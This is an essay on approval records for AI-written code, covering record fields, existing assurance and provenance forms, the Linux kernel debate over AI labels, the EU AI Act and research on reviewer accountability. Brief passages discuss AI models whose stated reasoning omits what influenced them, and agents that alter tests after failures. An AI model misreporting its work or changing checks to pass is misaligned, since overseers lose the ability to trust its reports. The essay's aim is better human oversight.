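An *approval record* is a written account of what someone approved, what evidence they relied on and what they left unchecked. Suppose a company approved the file function for lunch menus and now wants to use it for salaries. Someone has to find out whether the original reviewer tested names containing `../` or saw no need to. Most review tools log who clicked "approve" and when, but not why, so the log isn't enough to tell whether the old approval covers the new use.

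Asking the reviewer later is a poor substitute for a written record. They may have left the company, and people misremember their own judgements once they know how things turned out. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students, before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, to estimate the chances of various events. The students later tended to remember giving higher estimates than they had for events they believed had happened. After a leak, a reviewer might likewise sincerely but wrongly remember having had doubts when they approved the work.

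### What a later investigator needs to know

A typical approval of the original, unsafe function might look like this:

```text
Pull request 412: Add read_user_file
Approved by Mira Okafor, 3 December 2026, 16:42
"Looks good, nice and clean. Tests pass."
```

The record should identify the exact version the reviewer approved. If Bob's salary file leaks in March, an investigator first has to establish whether the code that leaked it is the code Okafor approved. Someone may have edited it since, just as an AI altered Deloitte's citations after the review. A *hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents, can identify the version of any file, because changing even one letter produces a different hash. Git identifies commits the same way.

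The investigator then needs to know the intended use. If Okafor approved the function for lunch menus, the mistake lay with whoever reused it for salaries. The investigator also needs to know which claims she accepted. "Looks good" could mean that the function returns the file Alice asks for, or that it never returns anyone else's. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a test that fetches report.pdf supports only the first claim.

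A list of checks not done is just as important. Without one, the record might not show whether a reviewer tried `../` or never thought of it. The list also shows an investigator where to look first. A note of any dissent shows whether somebody raised the problem and why others overruled them. The approver's name is more useful with a line on what they were competent to judge. The record should also state the conditions for reopening the approval, so that colleagues can tell when its reasons no longer hold.

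Here is a fuller record, this time for the repaired function.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Commit 7c1e9a4, running on Python 3.13 and Linux |
| Intended use | Return files from a logged-in user's private folder. The browser supplies the file name. |
| Claim 1 | The function never returns a file from outside the user's folder. |
| Evidence for claim 1 | It refused `../bob/salaries.pdf` and `/etc/passwd`. The property-based test passed on 10,000 generated names and failed when Okafor deleted the folder check. |
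| Claim 2 | It returns the files that are in the folder. |
| Evidence for claim 2 | It opened three sample files, one of them in a subfolder. |
| Assumption | User names contain only letters and digits. The registration page refused `../../etc` and an empty name. |
| Checks not done | Whether someone could replace a file with a link after the folder check but before the function reads it. Very large files. |
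| Dissent | Arun Patel would have the browser send file numbers instead of names. The team declined because users' saved links would stop working. |
| Who did what | Claude Code wrote the function and the example test. Okafor wrote the property-based test. |
| Approver | Mira Okafor, website programmer, 3 December 2026. She did not assess the server's settings. |
| Conditions | Ten employees may use it until 17 December, when permission expires unless Patel has checked the risk from links. Reopen if the rules for user names change or another program calls the function. |

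A colleague could repeat every test in this record. If a file leaked through a link, they would know that nobody had ruled out such a leak and that only ten people should have had access. The expiry date guards against what happened at JPMorgan, where nobody checked whether the model's owners had met a condition of its approval.

Even so, a reviewer can list only the checks they thought of. Okafor's record contains no evidence about where the function gets the user name. If the page took it from the browser instead of the login session, Alice could ask for Bob's folder, and all of the tests above would still pass. An investigator could notice this gap by comparing the statement of intended use, which mentions a logged-in user, with the evidence, which doesn't confirm that part.

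Writing such a record for every change would take too much time. Suppose a record takes ten minutes to write and saves three hours whenever someone investigates an approval. A company that makes 1,000 approvals a year and investigates 20 of them would spend 167 hours on records and save 60. But if 15 of the 20 investigations concerned the 100 riskiest approvals, records for those alone would take 17 hours and save 45. Writing records for the other 900 would be worthwhile only if it also led to better decisions.

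### Forms that already exist

Software teams often keep *architecture decision records*, short notes on major design choices. Nygard proposed them in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), with headings for the title, status, context, decision and consequences. He worried that newcomers puzzled by an old decision could only accept or change it blindly. If a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old note and marks it as superseded. These notes preserve the reasons for a design well, but the standard headings don't include one for evidence that the finished code is correct.

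An *assurance case* connects claims to evidence through an explicit argument. Engineers use assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, usually to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the file function, the claim is that no name leads outside the folder. The evidence includes 10,000 names that didn't, but they can't show on their own that no name ever will. The argument covers the remaining names, because the function works out the real destination of every path and refuses any outside the folder. Writing this out shows a reader which step depends on the assumption about user names.

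Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wants them to look for ways it could be unsafe instead. The entries for dissent and checks not done partly address her objection, but only if someone has a reason to fill them in honestly.

Medical device makers have to hold *design reviews* at planned stages. Until February 2026, American rules required a review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review, and the company had to record the design, the date and the reviewers. The Food and Drug Administration then replaced most of its own text with the international standard ISO 13485. The standard also requires a record of any actions the reviewers found necessary, which helps later readers see whether anyone followed them up. Its clause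 on design review requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists to take part, but doesn't expressly require someone without direct responsibility for the stage.

*Build provenance* records how a program was built. SLSA, a set of security levels for software supply chains, defines a provenance statement that lists the program's hash, the system that built it and the source code used. At the higher levels, the build system signs the statement cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. In a related framework, in-toto, the person or machine that performs each step signs a list of the step's inputs and outputs. The project's owner signs a separate list of the required steps and who may perform them, so software can detect a skipped step.

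With provenance, the investigator in Bob's case could prove that the program on the server came from commit 7c1e9a4. They could also prove where the unsafe version came from, because a signature shows a program's origin, not whether it protects private files.

| Form | What it captures best | What an approver would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture decision record | Why a team chose a design, and what it expected to follow | Exact version, tests, gaps |
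| Assurance case | How the evidence supports each claim | Dissent, conditions for reopening |
| Medical design review | Who took part, when, and what they wanted done | Evidence for each claim |
| Signed provenance | Exact version and origin | Intended use and every reason for approval |

Bank supervisors don't prescribe what form an approval record should take. The Federal Reserve's current guidance has only a short paragraph on documentation, which mentions keeping track of recommendations, responses and exceptions.

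### Labelling AI's part in the work

Some projects put a label in the commit message when AI helped with a change. The Linux kernel project tried this in 2026 and then gave it up.

Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the AI tool's name and the model version. In July, Christian Brauner proposed replacing these details with "LLM" (large language model). He argued that naming products gave their makers free advertising and gave maintainers little information, according to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*. At least one maintainer was already deleting the labels before accepting changes. With the shorter label, if a particular model turned out to make the same mistake repeatedly, nobody could use the labels to find its other commits.

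Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested recording what someone used the AI for, such as "design, codegen, tests". This is more useful to a reviewer than either version of the official label because it shows when one AI wrote both the code and its tests, so that both may contain the same misunderstanding.

The developers also disagreed about what the label was for. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Jeff Layton argued that the data were flawed and that nobody had a clear purpose for collecting them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the label was already useful for many patches in his areas. Others in the thread said they used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. They needed it only when the patch arrived, so the label didn't have to be permanent.

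On 8 October, kernel maintainers meeting in Prague decided to drop the requirement to declare AI use, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). By then, Kroah-Hartman also supported removing it. Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the forthcoming version 7.3 had the label, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed that AI use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. If AI helped with half of all commits, 44% of the unlabelled ones would be AI-assisted, so a reviewer who checked unlabelled commits less carefully would often be wrong to do so.

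The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, so Slashdot's headline goes too far. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report of the meeting in which they agreed that this information belongs in the *cover letter*, the message that introduces a set of patches. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* goes further, asking contributors to disclose the tools they used and the input they gave them in both cover letters and change descriptions. This includes the prompts themselves if a few of them produced most of the code.

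A cover letter reaches the reviewer at the right moment, but it stays in the mailing-list archive and isn't automatically added to the code's history. The LPAR post objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI introduced a defect. This is a loss for researchers, because the Vibe Security Radar can trace vulnerabilities to AI only through signatures in commits. But most people left off the AI label, so counts based on it would have been badly wrong anyway.

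*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, had dropped the label by November. Now only a human may sign off a contribution, and that person must review all AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. An AI that fixes a bug must also "indicate what could not be done", for example if it couldn't test the fix. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A statement of what couldn't be done probably helps a reviewer more than the label did, because it points to a specific gap.

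Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, gave a good example of disclosure in October. According to Slashdot, he said Claude Code had written the code, tests and first documentation for one of his patches and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the speed measurements himself. Readers could therefore see that the same AI had written the code, tested it and reviewed it. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in an unlucky order.

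### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight apply to *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay loans. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. Companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

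Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article mentions the danger of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble two of the three conditions for effective challenge in banking, but they don't include the third, independence.

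These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

None of this requires anyone to record why they approved an AI-made artifact. The logs concern the operation of a high-risk system, and an ordinary coding assistant isn't one, so the Act would not require Okafor to write anything. If an AI codes a credit model that counts as an AI system under the Act, the duties apply because of what the model does, whoever wrote it. The Act comes closest to requiring an approval record in its rules on identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before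 anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them but need not include their reasons.

Six months is also a short time to keep evidence about faults that can stay hidden for years. An organisation that wants to learn from its mistakes will usually have to keep approval records for as long as the artifact is in use.

### Which AI traces are worth keeping

The prompt is worth keeping because it shows what someone asked for and what they left out. For example, "A function that returns a file from the user's folder" doesn't mention privacy, which an investigator would want to know. The prompt also helps reviewers during the review. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, some reviewers checked the code against the prompt and others used the prompt as background. The record should also include the prompt's attachments and any standing instructions, since an instruction like "follow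 the style of the other files" is unclear without those files.

A prompt can't replace the code in the record, because running it again may produce different code. The model's name and version are therefore useful mainly for finding other work that might contain the same fault. The commands an agent ran and their output are also worth keeping. The program that runs the agent can record them, so the record doesn't depend on the model's account. They can show whether a test ran, which version it ran on, and whether the agent changed the test after it failed.

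A model's explanation of its own work is weaker evidence, because it may not describe how the model produced the result. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

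The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may have different rates, but an approver can't tell from one explanation whether it is complete.

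Explanations can still give a reviewer claims to test. When Fable 5.1 worked on Home Assistant's error-log page, it noted that files served in a certain way bypass the login check. A reviewer could test that statement, and the record should cite the test. The statement would be just as useful if the model had written it after finishing the code. Full transcripts may contain passwords or personal details, so an organisation might keep them for a limited time under restricted access and copy only the relevant parts into the record.

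### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

A record might improve the decision itself, because a reviewer who has to give reasons may look harder for them. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their judgements, and found that accountability helped only in certain conditions. People were most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience had a legitimate reason to ask and cared more about accuracy and how people decided than about a particular result.

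People tend to move towards what they know their audience wants to hear, and to defend decisions they have already made. Both problems often arise with an approval form, because the reviewer fills it in after deciding, for a manager who plainly wants the release to go ahead. Lerner and Tetlock would predict well-written reasons and little extra scrutiny from such a form.

Extra effort doesn't always help either. In some of the reviewed experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details. A reviewer who has to fill in twelve fields might likewise focus on trivial points because the form has room for them.

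Researchers have also compared holding people accountable for how they decide with holding them accountable for the outcome. Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) found that people who had backed a failing product put less further money into it if they expected to be judged on how they made decisions. Later results are more mixed. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability gave better judgements on simple tasks, where each clue contributes separately to the answer, but had no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Finding security flaws is often a task of the second kind, since a line of code may be safe or dangerous depending on a line elsewhere.

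Outcome accountability can also improve accuracy more than process accountability over a longer period. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their accuracy.

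The forecasters found out within months whether they had been right, but a code reviewer may never find out. An organisation that wants to copy the combined approach therefore needs a faster way to measure outcomes, and planted faults could provide one. The organisation could use its approval records to see how a reviewer decided, then use the planted faults to measure how often reviewers who work that way are wrong.

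Two flight-simulator studies bear more directly on automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that volunteers using an automated aid made fewer errors if they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had found no effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots, though 25 pilots were too few to rule out a moderate effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, which might only mean that careful people feel more responsible. Professional reviewers may be more like the pilots than the volunteers, since their jobs already make them accountable.

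### Committing to a judgement first

Another way to change the decision is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement for one ingredient. A simulated AI gave suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

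Participants using the three slower designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but still accepted some. The main comparison pools all three designs, so it doesn't show how much committing first helps by itself. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to other people. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that lets its reviewers choose their tools might end up with the least protective ones.

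*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a drawback to recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. In the experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They seem to have become attached to their own answers. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer, so time may not be the main objection to it.

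If reviewers become less likely to approve both correct and wrong work, their approvals may be no more trustworthy. Suppose reviewers originally accept 60% of wrong work and 90% of correct work, and committing first lowers these rates to 50% and 75%. In both cases, approval multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by two thirds. The reviewers catch more wrong work but also reject more correct work, and approved work is as likely to be wrong as before.

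Before reading code, a reviewer can write down what it must never do, even though writing out the whole answer would mean writing the program. For example, before opening the file function, Okafor could write "no user may see another user's files" and choose two names to try. This is easier to do well than guessing a diagnosis, and it doesn't commit her to a verdict she might later want to defend. Braz's experiment found that reviewers caught far more flaws after a one-sentence instruction to look for security problems, which offers some support. But none of these experiments tested an approval record for AI-made work, so the benefit is a reasonable guess.

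### When the record replaces the work

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister appointed by the British government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had most probably ignited against a very hot air duct. Designers had placed the duct near the fuel system decades earlier.

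Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared the Nimrod's safety case, an assurance case meant to find such dangers. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to discover the flaws and found that the people involved had wasted it. They assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe, so the work became a "tickbox" exercise. They wrongly rated a fire as improbable in the part of the aircraft where this one probably began. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without examining it properly.

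The Nimrod's safety case had the equivalent of a "checks not done" field. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, often with a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company did not make the scale of these gaps clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence, when it presented the work as complete at a meeting. The Ministry's own team did not read the reports carefully enough to find out. Recording a gap therefore achieves little unless someone who can withhold approval reads the entry. A count of open items on the first page would have been harder to miss.

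The safety case didn't create the danger, and the aircraft might have been lost even if no one had written one. But it gave officials a reason to believe that someone had examined the fuel system thoroughly, which may have made them less likely to look again. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, with far fewer documents. He also wanted the people who operated the equipment to write them, rather than outside contractors.

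### If an AI writes the reasons too

A completed twelve-row form used to suggest some care because it took time to fill in, but an AI can do it in seconds. For the unsafe version of the file function, it might write, "Claim: users cannot reach files outside their folder. Evidence: the code builds each path with Python's standard path tool, which handles paths safely." This entry is clear and specific, but it repeats the code's mistake of assuming that the path tool keeps users inside their folder.

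AI should be allowed to help fill in the approval record. Its most reliable help is with copying details such as the commit's hash, the model's version and the test results, which software can do without the mistakes a tired person might make. An AI can also propose claims that nobody thought of, such as one about where the user name comes from. The approver should write the intended use and the things that must never happen before reading the AI's suggestions, and should personally decide which gaps to accept. If the approver can't explain, without asking the AI, why a gap is tolerable, the record should name someone who can.

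An organisation can require evidence that another person can repeat, such as an input and its expected result. "The function refused `../bob/salaries.pdf`" would qualify, but "the path tool is safe" would not. Anyone who tried that input on the unsafe version would see Bob's salaries. An auditor should occasionally rerun the evidence from a random sample of records. If the sample has 30 records and every result holds up, as many as 11% of all the records could still contain a false result, by the same formula as for planted faults. A single failure would justify reopening that approval and checking others by the same reviewer or with evidence from the same AI.
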